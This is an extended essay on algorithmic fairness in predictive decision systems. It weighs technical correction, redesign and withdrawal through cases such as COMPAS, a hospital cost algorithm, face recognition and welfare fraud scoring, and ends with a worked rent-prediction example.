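Step 3 follows from the definition of technical correction, so most of the disagreement is about step 2. An auditor with a better measure can show that a target is wrong, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with medical spending, but can't show by measurement that a purpose is unjust, because that depends on what people owe each other.

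The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an injustice can remain while doing less harm, as happened when the clinic moved places from group A to group B.

Getting from step 4 to "withdraw the system" takes two more premises:

5. The organisation has no acceptable target or use to change to.
6. Stopping would not leave the people affected worse off, for instance because the staff who take over are more biased than the model.

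The hospital algorithm fits steps 1 to 4 but not step 5, because the hospital already had records of illness and could have predicted illness instead. Step 5 is more plausible for a court that wants to predict offending, since nobody has a fair record of who offends. Even then, the court might use its scores for something better, such as deciding whom to offer help. Some critics would drop step 6, because they think certain purposes are wrong regardless of what would replace them.

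### Fair errors and an unjust purpose

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) is a satire, written as an ordinary research paper, about a company that sends drones to collect old people with few social ties and turns them into food. A team audits the company's selection algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency. At first the algorithm selects 44.6% of cisgender white men, 11.2% of cisgender Black women, and less than 4% of every transgender or non-binary group. After the engineers add data on 3,000 more people, the rates for all 30 groups lie between 41% and 57%.

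This correction benefits nobody, since no group's rate falls and the average across the 30 groups rises from about 9% to about 50%. The team also adds an appeals process, which gives people ten seconds to tell the drone it has made a mistake and gives their relatives 30 days to complain afterwards. If the relatives think the decision was wrong, the company will sell them another old person at a discount.

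In Keyes and colleagues' paper, imaginary critics make the obvious objection that the audit "ignores whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". The example shows that a system can pass a fairness test and still be unacceptable, but it doesn't help us decide which real systems have an unacceptable purpose.

Narayanan applies the same point to a real system when he asks about a version of COMPAS without racial disparities. Opponents of preventive detention argue that jailing people for what they might do fails to respect them as responsible agents. On this view, the state wrongs each detained defendant even if it treats all groups alike. Other objections are that defendants cannot understand or challenge their scores, and that jailing many people from one neighbourhood harms those left behind. Narayanan takes no side on preventive detention, but thinks the focus on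 disparities has drawn attention away from these questions.

Defenders of repair can reply that the comparison with mulching is unfair. Hardly anyone would defend killing old people for food, but many thoughtful people accept that a court may sometimes detain a dangerous defendant. For them, the issue is how dangerous the defendant has to be. Narayanan describes research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending different lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

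Answers to hypothetical choices are uncertain evidence, and other methods might give a different result. But a court that accepted this finding could keep COMPAS and raise the threshold until the tool recommended detention for almost nobody. This would be a technical correction, because the tool's target and official use would stay the same. It would also nearly end detention based on risk scores, so it could satisfy someone who objects to that purpose.

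### More accurate systems that do more harm

Repair can also make a system better at something harmful. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made this argument about face recognition in a 2018 essay. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) cites them among scholars who think algorithms can satisfy fairness standards and still worsen oppression.

In the same year, the study "Gender Shades" found that commercial software that classifies people's gender from photographs was less accurate for some groups. According to *Facing Identity* (2024), this led computer scientists to call for datasets with more photographs of Black and Brown people. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote the study, wrote in 2019 that "full spectrum inclusion" could solve the problem, and pledged to prevent lethal uses of the technology and limit its abuse. Critics answered that including more people from oppressed communities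 would expose those communities to more surveillance.

Software that is equally accurate for everyone can still burden one group more than others. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) points out that African Americans and Hispanics are overrepresented in the mugshot databases that American police often search, partly because of biased policing. Suppose a city is 20% Black but 40% of the people in its database are Black. If the police search for people in the database at random and the software recognises all of them equally well, 40% of its matches will be Black residents. Making the software better at recognising everyone will increase the number of matches but leave that share unchanged.

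Repairing a biased system can itself involve wrongdoing. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann gives an example in the Princeton Engineering podcast interview *When It's Best to Let A.I. Go Unused*. Google wanted more dark-skinned faces in its data, and a subcontractor approached Black and homeless people in cities including Los Angeles and Atlanta. Its employees later told reporters that they had offered five-dollar gift cards and described the task as a "selfie game" or a survey. They had instructions to say no if people asked whether the phone was recording their faces. Zimmermann considers this exploitation of the communities that the inaccurate software had already harmed.

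That is a reason to collect data honestly, and it doesn't count against better-run repairs. People harmed by inaccurate software also have a strong claim to something better. American Scientist recounts the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for 18 hours after software wrongly matched him to a grainy image of someone stealing watches. More accurate software might have spared him, but so would a ban on using it. Harm reduction therefore favours correction over a ban only if the police would otherwise go on using the faulty version.

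Even then, the benefit of repair could disappear if the police respond to better software by using it more. Suppose a police force runs 1,000 searches a year and 2% of them identify the wrong person, for a total of 20 people. If a correction halves the error rate, but the force now trusts the software enough to run 3,000 searches, it will wrongly identify 30. A legal limit on searches could prevent this, so part of the case for repair depends on rules that engineers don't control.

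Zimmermann prefers a temporary halt to police use of face recognition. San Francisco banned such use partly because it affects races unequally, and in 2020 companies including Amazon and IBM stopped offering the technology to police pending regulation. Zimmermann wants one rule for the whole industry, since people's rights should not depend on which city they live in, and adds that the technology might become acceptable if policing were fairer.

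This argument against repair applies mainly to systems that burden the people they recognise, such as face recognition. When a hospital's algorithm becomes better at recognising sick Black patients, more of them get a nurse, so the objection to face recognition is not a good reason to leave such an algorithm uncorrected.

### Perfect predictions in an unequal society

Zimmermann, Elena Di Rosa and Hochan Kim make a more general argument in a 2020 *Boston Review* essay, "Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice". They note that developers' choices of concepts such as "high-risk individual" are moral as well as technical. Even if developers solved every problem of quality control, they argue, the systems would still learn from data produced under "pervasive and long-standing injustice". Long passages of the essay appear in A/UK's *Algorithms don't define "creditworthiness" or "high-risk individuals".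 Data scientists do*.

Green uses a hypothetical perfect model to show why this matters. In the example, 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would commit a crime if released before trial, and the model identifies exactly those people. Its scores are calibrated for both races and it makes no errors, so it satisfies all the conditions in the impossibility theorem. A court that followed it would jail 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants.

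Green accepts that the racial difference in offending is not just a result of biased arrests, but attributes it to past and present discrimination, which has left many Black Americans in conditions that lead to crime. Jailing more of them would punish Black communities for an injustice they have already suffered. This objection does not depend on label bias, so an unbiased measure of offending would not answer it.

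Green explains the disagreement with two ideas of equality from law and philosophy. Formal equality means treating people alike if they are alike in the relevant way when the decision is made. Substantive equality also considers the social hierarchies that made people different and how the decision will affect them. A college that admits students strictly by grades can satisfy formal equality even when white applicants have had better schools. Affirmative action would admit more Black students, but the competition for admission would matter as much as before. Green recommends reducing the difference in schooling and creating more ways to live well without a degree.

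For a public body that is worried about a biased decision, Green sets out three steps:

1. Ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. If either is true, look for reforms that would reduce the difference before the decision, or the harm after it.
3. Only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

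If the answer to both questions in the first step is no, Green thinks the usual fairness methods are appropriate. Technical correction therefore has a role, though Green expects it to be small in high-stakes decisions about unequal groups.

Reforms to pretrial justice can begin before the court's decision, with better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime, and with decriminalising behaviour that the state criminalised to subjugate minorities. Courts could also change the consequences of the decision by detaining fewer people and responding to risk with support. Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Algorithms could help by finding people who qualify for benefits or for having old criminal records removed.

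Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, but the escape is only moral, because the mathematical theorem still applies. If a court offers counselling instead of jail, a false alarm does less damage, so unequal false positive rates matter less. But when counselling places are scarce, the people the model misses lose something valuable. The clinic had this problem even though its programme offered only help.

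A further, practical reply is that a judge with 40 cases to decide in a morning cannot improve the schools, and better schools in ten years would not help decide those cases. Releasing risky defendants without support could also harm their neighbours, who may have suffered the same discrimination. Green answers that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime. If that is right, the judge has less reason to detain people but still needs some way to decide the remaining cases, and a less biased score might help.

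In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) propose replacing fairness with redress, which they call "algorithmic reparation". An organisation would use its algorithms to help make up for past wrongs instead of treating groups evenly from now on. Green warns that such proposals usually require scores to mean different things for different groups, which American antidiscrimination law would generally forbid. That legal obstacle is one reason Green looks for reforms outside the scoring system.

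Alice Xiang, who leads work on AI ethics at Sony, has a similar view of society but is more hopeful about repair. Xiang compares AI to a mirror that reflects just and unjust patterns, and asks what people can learn from the reflection and how to make AI fairer. Zimmermann prefers to call data a magnifying glass, because organisations can apply a model on a large scale and people are less likely to question a decision that looks objective. If Zimmermann is right, a model that reflects society accurately can make inequality worse, and correcting the model's errors won't prevent that.

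### Whether repair delays deeper reform

Some critics think corrections do harm by making bad institutions look acceptable. Narayanan illustrates this with software that screens job applicants by video or through games. Employers often have no good way to predict who will do a job well, and buying such software lets them avoid admitting it. Narayanan therefore calls correcting the software's bias "a bandage for a bandage".

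Vendors of hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A company could equalise the scores of men and women with such a tool and still be judging applicants on irrelevant details. Narayanan also says that employers mostly use these products for low-paid jobs. The indignity of being judged this way therefore falls mainly on poorer applicants, and no test of a single system will detect that disparity.

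Narayanan concedes that nobody knows whether technical corrections delay reform or are merely ineffective. To find out, researchers would need to know what an institution would have done without the correction. *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) argues that piecemeal reform ignores the power structures around algorithms and has been "largely unsuccessful". Even if piecemeal reform has failed, that doesn't show that it prevented anything better.

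Attempts to repair a system have sometimes helped the case against it. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check despite the Participation Council's objection to its purpose, but the city's alderman stopped it because of how the corrected model performed in its pilot. Narayanan also credits public pressure over discrimination with real changes, including a British police force's revision of a tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

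The possibility that a correction will delay full reform has to be weighed against the harm it would prevent now. Suppose a system harms 1,000 people a year, a correction would spare 100 of them, and a full reform would spare everyone. If the reform would arrive five years after the correction, the system will harm 4,500 people before then. Refusing the correction does less harm overall only if it brings the reform forward by more than six months. If the correction would spare 700 people a year, the system will harm 1,500 people over the five years, and refusing the correction would have to bring the reform forward by more than three and a half years.

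So a large correction is worth making unless it would delay reform considerably, but a small correction may not be worth even a short delay. This calculation leaves out that the people harmed while a campaigner holds out for an ideal alternative have usually not agreed to the sacrifice, and that the alternative may never arrive. A person who can spare them serious harm without giving up much therefore has a duty not to wait, unless there is good evidence that the correction would block something better. The duty is much weaker when the correction only improves a number on a dashboard, as some of the corrections in Ontario did.

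Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, supports this duty in "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?". Her essay is paired with Narayanan's in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a collection of opposing views. According to the editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Mitchell holds that making algorithms fair is an important moral aim, but that no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". In a review of the book, Shea (2026) quotes her claim that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts".

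In their essays, Mitchell and Narayanan both reject a single formula for fairness. But Mitchell still treats a fairer algorithm as worth working towards, while Narayanan thinks that only the whole decision system can be fair or unfair. Mitchell's claim that no system can be completely fair does not support withdrawing a biased one. An organisation that insisted on complete fairness would never use a system at all, and the people who replaced the system would not be completely fair either.

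### Who may decide on the purpose

Even if critics are right that a system's purpose is unjust, there is still the question of who has the authority to change it. Narayanan discusses Amazon's 2016 decision about where to offer free same-day delivery. The company said it had considered only cost and efficiency, but white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Depending on how researchers define fairness, Amazon would have to close all, some or none of this gap. Narayanan thinks that choice should be made through democratic politics, which for him includes public debate as well as elections.

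Democratic authority can be an argument for repair. If a legislature has lawfully decided to detain dangerous defendants, an engineer who disagrees may refuse to build the tool, but has no special right to overrule the public. Correcting the tool's errors respects the decision while distributing its burdens more fairly. Narayanan also warns that many Americans oppose redistribution, so a fairness measure that covertly redistributes will meet fierce resistance once people notice.

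Critics of correction appeal to democracy too. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim want society as a whole to ask in advance, "Should we even use weak AI in this domain at all?" (quoted from their essay in Downes, *Technology Can't Fix Algorithmic Injustice*). By weak AI they mean systems for particular tasks, such as scoring. They reject the idea that only experts can take part. Zimmermann notes in the podcast that voters already debate medical and environmental policy without being doctors or climate scientists. A book by Simons, described in Boston Review (2024), goes further and calls for public participation at every stage, on the grounds that expert oversight is not enough to make a system legitimate.

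Both sides can accept democratic control but disagree about whether the public has exercised it. Amsterdam's council members first heard of Smart Check in the month its pilot was due to start, after years of development. It would be odd to defend the model's purpose as the public's choice when the public's representatives had not known about the model.

Majority approval would not settle every moral question either. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a satirical sequel to *A Mulching Proposal*, presents a language model that can adapt the selection of victims to any society's values, so one society might choose the elderly and another immigrants. The satire targets designers who think that serving everybody's preferences is enough, when people also have rights against a majority. Such rights allowed the court in The Hague to strike down SyRI even though parliament had passed the law behind it.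 They matter particularly for migrants, who often cannot vote for the governments that score them.

### Amnesty and Weerts on fraud scoring

Detecting welfare fraud is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about whether any acceptable model could serve it. Amnesty International believes none could. Its report *Automating Suspicion*, published on 11 June 2026, says that risk profiling is incompatible with human rights law (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). The organisation wants governments to ban risk profiling in migration, crime control and the detection of social security fraud. In Amnesty's announcement, Alexander Laufer says "there is no technical way to fix societal issues". He argues that data about people are never objective, so a model that uses them to predict fraud will inevitably target groups that have already suffered discrimination.

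When Amnesty criticised Denmark's welfare algorithms in November 2024, most of its demands would have allowed a corrected model to continue. Fortune (2024) describes one model that used nationality to look for people who had moved abroad while still claiming benefits. According to Amnesty, 90% of the cases opened because of this model turned out not to be fraud. Amnesty called for transparency, audits and a ban on data about citizenship. In a statement from its Irish branch, it also said that Denmark must stop the fraud detection system until the authorities had made sure it was not social scoring, which the EU prohibits.

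Weerts, whose study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights criticised reweighting, is more cautious about a ban. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, Weerts agrees with Amnesty "to some extent". But Weerts, "still an engineer at heart", thinks fraud scoring should be possible in some cases if an organisation really does it well. Equalising a measure isn't enough, because there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and many of them would not serve the purpose of seeking equality.

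Laufer's argument is about what is possible in principle. According to Weerts, Amnesty argues instead that the government has proved so bad at fraud scoring that it should perhaps stop. This argument is easier to defend because it depends only on a record of failures, and the Netherlands has had several. It also allows a government to regain permission to use fraud scoring by doing better.

The argument that biased data makes repair impossible would also rule out relying on caseworkers' judgement, much as Mayson argued about judges. Investigating people at random would avoid this bias, but it would subject many people who have done nothing wrong to investigation. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, 79% had broken no rules. The Danish model's figure of 90% is not strictly comparable, because the country and the definition of wrongdoing differ. Still, it is hard to argue that a model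 with such a record spares innocent people from investigation.

Weerts's own doubt is that the money an organisation spends on development, maintenance and the necessary experts might be better spent on preventing fraud. For organisations that do go ahead, Weerts has helped nearly 30 Dutch bodies, including government institutions and campaign groups, to write a guideline on profiling algorithms. The guideline isn't binding, which is a weakness for anyone who accepts Amnesty's view of the government's record.

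### Redesign as a third position

Critics can reject technical correction without recommending that a system be withdrawn. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues argue in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) that the central ethical problem with criminal risk tools is their purpose, not their bias or accuracy. They would use data to find out what leads people to offend and what would help, instead of using it to predict who will offend.

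Barabas and colleagues point out that courts have not always used risk assessments for prediction. In the 1920s, clinicians assessed offenders to choose treatment for them. In the 1970s, as faith in rehabilitation declined, researchers developed statistical tools based on fixed facts such as criminal history. These tools predicted better, but courts could use them only to decide whom not to release. Later tools added factors that can change, such as employment and drug use, so that officials could plan support. Barabas and colleagues approve of that aim but object to the method, because the tools still rely on regression, which finds factors correlated with crime that do not necessarily cause it.

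Suppose a court finds that unemployed defendants miss more hearings, perhaps because many of them live far from both jobs and the courthouse and have no car. A free bus ticket would then get them to court, while job training would do little. A regression on past records would predict missed hearings equally well whether unemployment or distance was the cause. The court could learn more by giving bus tickets to a random half of defendants and comparing attendance.

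Barabas and colleagues propose using machine learning to suggest possible causes of crime, which researchers would then test with a causal model. They want to break a cycle in which the justice system increases crime. Prison can weaken family ties and make it harder to find work, so someone a court jails as high-risk may be more likely to reoffend after release. If that person did reoffend, a model that only predicts reoffending would appear accurate.

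The redesign has two weaknesses. Researchers would still have to judge success by some recorded outcome. If they used rearrests, a programme that moved people out of heavily policed neighbourhoods would appear to reduce crime even if behaviour didn't change. The information could also still be used for its old purpose. Barabas and colleagues cite cases in which judges sentenced people using a score meant for planning probation. A defendant who admits a drug problem to get treatment could receive a longer sentence as a result, unless the law keeps the two uses apart.

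Narayanan would redesign the whole decision process, which he calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy". At its three levels, officials set goals, turn them into policies and apply those policies to individual cases. Fairness research has concentrated on the model, which belongs mostly to the second level, but Narayanan sees opportunities for reform at all three.

Officials would have to state their values in a form the public can inspect when they set goals. Narayanan says that the shift to algorithms in allocating donated organs prioritized total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public awareness or debate. People often discover what they value only when they compare actual policies, so officials might need to revise their goals after seeing how a trial model would apply them.

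Policies would target the effect of an action instead of the likelihood of an event. For example, two students may be equally likely to drop out of college, one because of failing grades and the other to run a well-funded start-up. Advice would help the first student much more, but a prediction of dropping out does not distinguish between them, and equalising its errors between groups would not change that.

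In individual cases, people would get explanations, a chance to correct their data and appeals to someone who can make exceptions. Narayanan thinks the lack of such protections explains many of the worst failures, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Agencies have been more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide appeals, because appeals require staff and agencies often automate to save on staff. Narayanan admits that nobody yet knows how best to balance efficiency and protection.

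Explaining scores, hearing appeals and publishing a court's goals could help even when the model stays the same, and these changes don't require anyone to believe that the model's data are neutral. They would do less for someone who rejects the system's purpose altogether, because defendants would still be in jail for crimes they had not committed.

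## Tests for choosing between correction, redesign and withdrawal

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The paper calls this predictive optimization and proposes that, by default, nobody should use such a system until its developer has answered a fixed set of objections.

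The definition is narrow. It excludes a college's rule of admitting everyone above a certain test score, because the rule doesn't use machine learning. It also excludes a model that copies admissions officers' past decisions, because it doesn't predict the future, and a model that ranks high schools, because it doesn't judge individuals. A model that predicts each applicant's first-year grades meets all three conditions. So does COMPAS, but Amsterdam's Smart Check probably doesn't, because it learned from staff's opinions of past applications. Wang and colleagues do not claim that systems outside the definition are acceptable.

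### Seven recurring flaws

The researchers reviewed 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and data-science competitions, and found 47 likely examples of predictive optimization. They studied eight that were widespread, well documented, still in use and important in people's lives. These included COMPAS, the Allegheny child welfare tool and the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, as well as tools for hiring, lending, life insurance, student dropout and suicide risk. Developers usually promised accuracy, fairness and lower costs. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that undermine those promises:

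1. A good prediction can lead to a bad decision. A lender that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.
2. The target differs from what the organisation cares about, a problem that no correction based on the same records can detect. One hiring company judges tutors by client ratings, although students' ratings of teachers are notoriously biased.
3. The people being scored differ from those in the training data. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind the tool, so its thresholds recommend too much detention.
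4. Many outcomes are hard to predict. In one study, models with thousands of facts about each child predicted the children's well-being about as badly as simple models with a few.
5. Performance differs between groups, and equalising one error rate leaves the causes of the difference in place. A college might achieve more by recruiting at neglected high schools than by adjusting its admissions scores.
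6. People cannot effectively challenge decisions. A glitch gave some families in Allegheny County the wrong scores, but the families had no way to find out. Proper explanations and appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves.
7. People adapt to the measure. An American proposal would have allocated kidneys by how many years of life each patient stood to gain. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have had better chances of a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys.

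Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system, 56 combinations in all. They classified the evidence as concrete in 22 combinations and partial or circumstantial in the other 34. They attribute many of the gaps in evidence to secretive developers and a lack of research. But they chose the flaws and the cases at the same time, so this result is weaker evidence than if they had tested a finished list of flaws on new systems.

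They also say that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws. The hospital algorithm is a partial counterexample. Changing its prediction target greatly reduced the second flaw in a test on records, but patients still had no way to challenge their scores.

To help people apply the list, the researchers wrote a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, based on common failures in the cases they studied. Developers can use it before launching a system, and campaigners and journalists can use it to challenge one.

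### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues conclude that every application of predictive optimization is "illegitimate by default" unless its developer can explain how it avoids the seven flaws. They reason that the public has tolerated these systems because of developers' promises. Since the flaws come from steps that all such systems share, a new system will probably have them too. Campaigners currently have to prove harm one system at a time, often without access to the data.

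The amount of justification a developer owes depends on how the system is used. Wang and colleagues demand more justification from governments than from private companies, and more when people cannot go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. For example, a travel agency needs little justification for predicting who wants a holiday and sending them advertisements.

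One objection is that this asks more of algorithms than of other ways of making decisions. A judge who sets bail also predicts behaviour from arrest records, and no one has to prove that the judge is accurate before the judge starts hearing cases. Wang and colleagues cite research by Johnson and Zhang, who point out that officials rarely test written rules either, and that organised groups can lobby their way into a favoured category.

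Wang and colleagues reply that people can understand a simple rule, plan around it and argue about it. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, health workers were among the first to get them, partly as a reward for the risks they had taken. A model that ranked people by their risk of death could not have taken that reason into account. This is a good argument for written rules, but it gives little support to a judge's intuition, which people can't inspect either. If Utah had withdrawn the Public Safety Assessment by default, defendants would have faced judges whose decisions were far harsher than its recommendations.

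The researchers allow an exception that answers much of the objection. A flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. With this exception, the rule mainly determines who has to supply the evidence. Developers should supply it because they have the records and can run the tests. For the same reason, a court that wants to go back to relying on its judges should have to publish data on their decisions.

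### How much risk justifies jail

The seven flaws concern whether a system does what its owner promises. But even when a system is accurate, the risk it finds may be too low to justify a decision. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), tried to find out how much risk would justify jailing someone before trial. American law allows this when public safety outweighs the defendant's liberty, but it provides no method for comparing the two.

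Stevenson and Mayson asked people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of a given crime. Respondents had to imagine themselves as both the prisoner and the victim, so they could not favour the side they expected to be on. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

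By this standard, jailing someone for a month is justified only if it prevents at least one serious assault on average. In a study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such offence. If that offence was an aggravated assault, detention would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Arrest records miss many crimes, but even if only one violent offence in ten led to an arrest, the harm would still be four times the benefit. Stevenson and Mayson think no existing tool can justify detention because of figures like the 2.5%.

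The calculation is rough because some violent offences are much worse than an assault and the study leaves out the risk that a defendant will flee. Many people also feel that a defendant's suffering should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson answer that this feeling is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, though they admit it is strong and do not claim to resolve the conflict.

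Even if correction made COMPAS's 2.5% risk estimate perfectly calibrated for every group, the court would still be jailing 40 people to prevent one offence. A more accurate tool would help only if it could find defendants who were almost certain to commit a serious crime within weeks.

### More places or better predictions

When a system offers help, a mistaken flag does less harm, but the organisation still has to decide how to spend its money. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares spending on better predictions with spending on more places, using a "prediction-access ratio":

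ratio = gain from slightly wider access / gain from slightly better prediction

If the two improvements cost the same, a ratio above 1 favours wider access. Suppose a programme has places for a share α of the population, and its model explains a share γ² of the variation in how much people would benefit. Perdomo proves that if benefits follow a bell curve and places are scarce, the ratio is roughly

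γ / α

A tutoring scheme might have places for 1% of pupils and a model that explains only 1% of the variation in benefit. Then α is 0.01, γ is 0.1 and the ratio is about 10. The scheme should add places unless widening access by a small step costs about ten times as much as raising γ by the same amount. A better model only changes who gets the existing places, but each new place helps another pupil.

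*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies programmes that aim to find the people in greatest need. The researchers trained a model on German employment records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would stay out of work. The data covered 274,515 people, and they tested the model on later cases than those used to train it. It explained 15% of the variation in time out of work, which is typical for such predictions.

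About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year. If the employment office had used the model to select 10% of jobseekers for support, it would have reached 28% of these long-term cases, nearly three times as many as by choosing at random. To reach 75% of them, it would have had to select about 40% of jobseekers.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because improving a model does the most good when it explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Most real systems fall between these extremes, where a small increase in the number of places usually reaches more people than an equal increase in the share of variation explained. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than their complex model, and selecting somewhat more people could make up the difference.

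These results support wider access only when selection does not harm people. Perdomo excludes harmful interventions, so the ratio cannot justify jailing more people. The results also assume that the model predicts the right outcome. The German model predicted who would be unemployed for a long time, but those may not be the people an adviser could help most. *Predictive vs Causal Targeting of Social Interventions*, a talk based on randomised trials of several programmes, describes risk predictions as "at best a noisy proxy" for targeting help.

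### One prediction of missed rent, two uses

An invented example combines these tests. A city has 20,000 renting households, and a model predicts which of them will miss a rent payment in the next six months. The city offers a $1,000 grant to each household the model flags. Landlords then obtain the scores and reject all flagged applicants.

| Households | Number | City's use | Landlords' use |
|---|---|---|---|
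| Flagged, would miss rent | 1,000 | Get a grant | Cannot rent a home |
| Flagged, would pay | 1,500 | Get a grant they may not need | Cannot rent a home |
| Not flagged, would miss rent | 1,000 | Get no grant | Can rent, and the landlord loses money |
| Not flagged, would pay | 16,500 | Get no grant | Can rent |

The model is equally accurate in both uses, but its 1,500 mistaken flags cost the city some money in one and shut people out of housing in the other. Five questions, asked in order, help decide what should happen to each use.

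*Is the purpose acceptable?* Few people would object to helping tenants stay in their homes, provided the city uses their payment records for nothing else. A landlord may also reasonably want to avoid unpaid rent. That purpose becomes harder to defend when every landlord uses the same scores, because a flagged household then has nowhere to rent. The landlords' use is therefore doubtful at this stage, but not clearly wrong.

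*Can anyone measure what matters?* The city cares about hardship, but missed rent is a poor proxy for it. Large letting companies may record a payment as missed after one day, while small landlords wait a week. Some tenants skip meals so that they never miss a payment. The city can interview a random sample of tenants about hardship and train the model to predict their answers.

Landlords want to know whether an applicant would pay the rent on a particular flat. A family that fell behind on a rent of $1,600 might easily manage $1,000, but the old records don't show this. Landlords never see how rejected applicants would have paid, and few would accept a random sample of them to find out.

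*Does the action help?* A grant can help a tenant who has lost a month's wages keep their home, but not one whose rent exceeds their income every month. If there isn't enough money for everyone, the city can choose among similar households by lottery, then compare how many of those with and without grants are still in their homes. It may find that some households need a cheaper flat more than a grant.

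Rejecting a tenant protects the landlord, but the household still has to live somewhere. It may end up in a worse, more expensive flat and miss the rent there. Of every ten flagged households that landlords reject, four would have missed a payment and six would have paid. Whether these rejections are justified depends on how much worse it is to be refused a home than to lose some rent. Researchers could survey people about this, much as Stevenson and Mayson did about jail.

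*Can people contest the decision?* A household the model missed could apply for a grant directly, and a caseworker could approve it within days. A rejected tenant may not know a score exists. By the time they have corrected a mistake in their records, the landlord will probably have let the flat to someone else.

*Is there a better alternative?* Suppose the city could spend $300,000 on extra data that would help the model find 50 more of the households about to miss rent. The same money would pay for 300 more grants. If one in five of the next households on the list is about to miss rent, those grants would reach 60 of them, which is slightly better than buying the data. If the figure were one in ten, they would reach only 30, and the data would be better. A simpler alternative for landlords is to compare each applicant's income with the rent. The city could also set up a fund to cover landlords'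 losses when tenants cannot pay.

The city should keep its programme but redesign it by making hardship the target, accepting direct applications and running a trial of the grants. Technical correction could then help. If the new model found 60% of struggling households in one district and only 40% in another, separate thresholds for the two districts could close the gap.

Landlords should stop using the scores. The scores can't measure what landlords need to know, rejected tenants can't appeal in time, and an income check would do less harm. Equalising the error rates would only spread the wrongful rejections more evenly between groups. It might be acceptable to redesign the system so that a high score leads the landlord to ask for cover from the city's fund instead of rejecting the applicant.

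### Who should answer the questions

Tenants, landlords and city engineers would probably answer these questions differently, so it matters who takes part. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) designed *The Situate AI Guidebook* to help American public agencies discuss a proposed system before anyone builds it. They worked with 32 people: managers, developers and frontline workers, mostly from four agencies, and community advocates from three groups.

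The guidebook has 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and models, and 24 on how the agency would govern the system. For one question, staff imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what problems it might then cause elsewhere. Participants had seen why such questions need to come early. One developer described being asked to build a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, and realising that it would have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate.

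The process has four stages. A facilitator chooses the topics and participants. The participants then select and discuss the questions. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and online. Participants don't have to agree, because those who helped design the process thought differences in values would make consensus unrealistic. Some frontline workers wanted to meet separately first, since they might not feel able to contradict their managers.

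The guidebook's main weakness is that the people a system would affect join the process late. Its current version is for agency staff, and members of the public comment only after staff have made a recommendation. One community advocate said feedback often arrives when "the tool is already created". Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends seeking public input as early as possible, ideally when an organisation first thinks of a project.

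It is also unclear whether the guidebook changes decisions. The four agencies planned to try it, but no results seem to have been published, and Kawakami and colleagues have described version 1 as a work in progress. Discussion can fail if nobody has to act on it, as when Amsterdam continued with Smart Check against its Participation Council's advice.

In the rent example, tenants should help define hardship and design the appeals, because they know which problems the records miss. Caseworkers can say whether grants arrive in time, and independent analysts should check the measurements and the trial. The elected council should decide whether the purpose is acceptable before the city signs a contract, while it can still easily refuse.

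Landlords shouldn't have the final say on their own use of the scores, since they benefit from it and rejected tenants are harmed. The guidebook was written for public agencies, so it gives those tenants no role in the decision. A legislature or housing regulator would have to set the rules, and could require landlords to justify the scores before using them.
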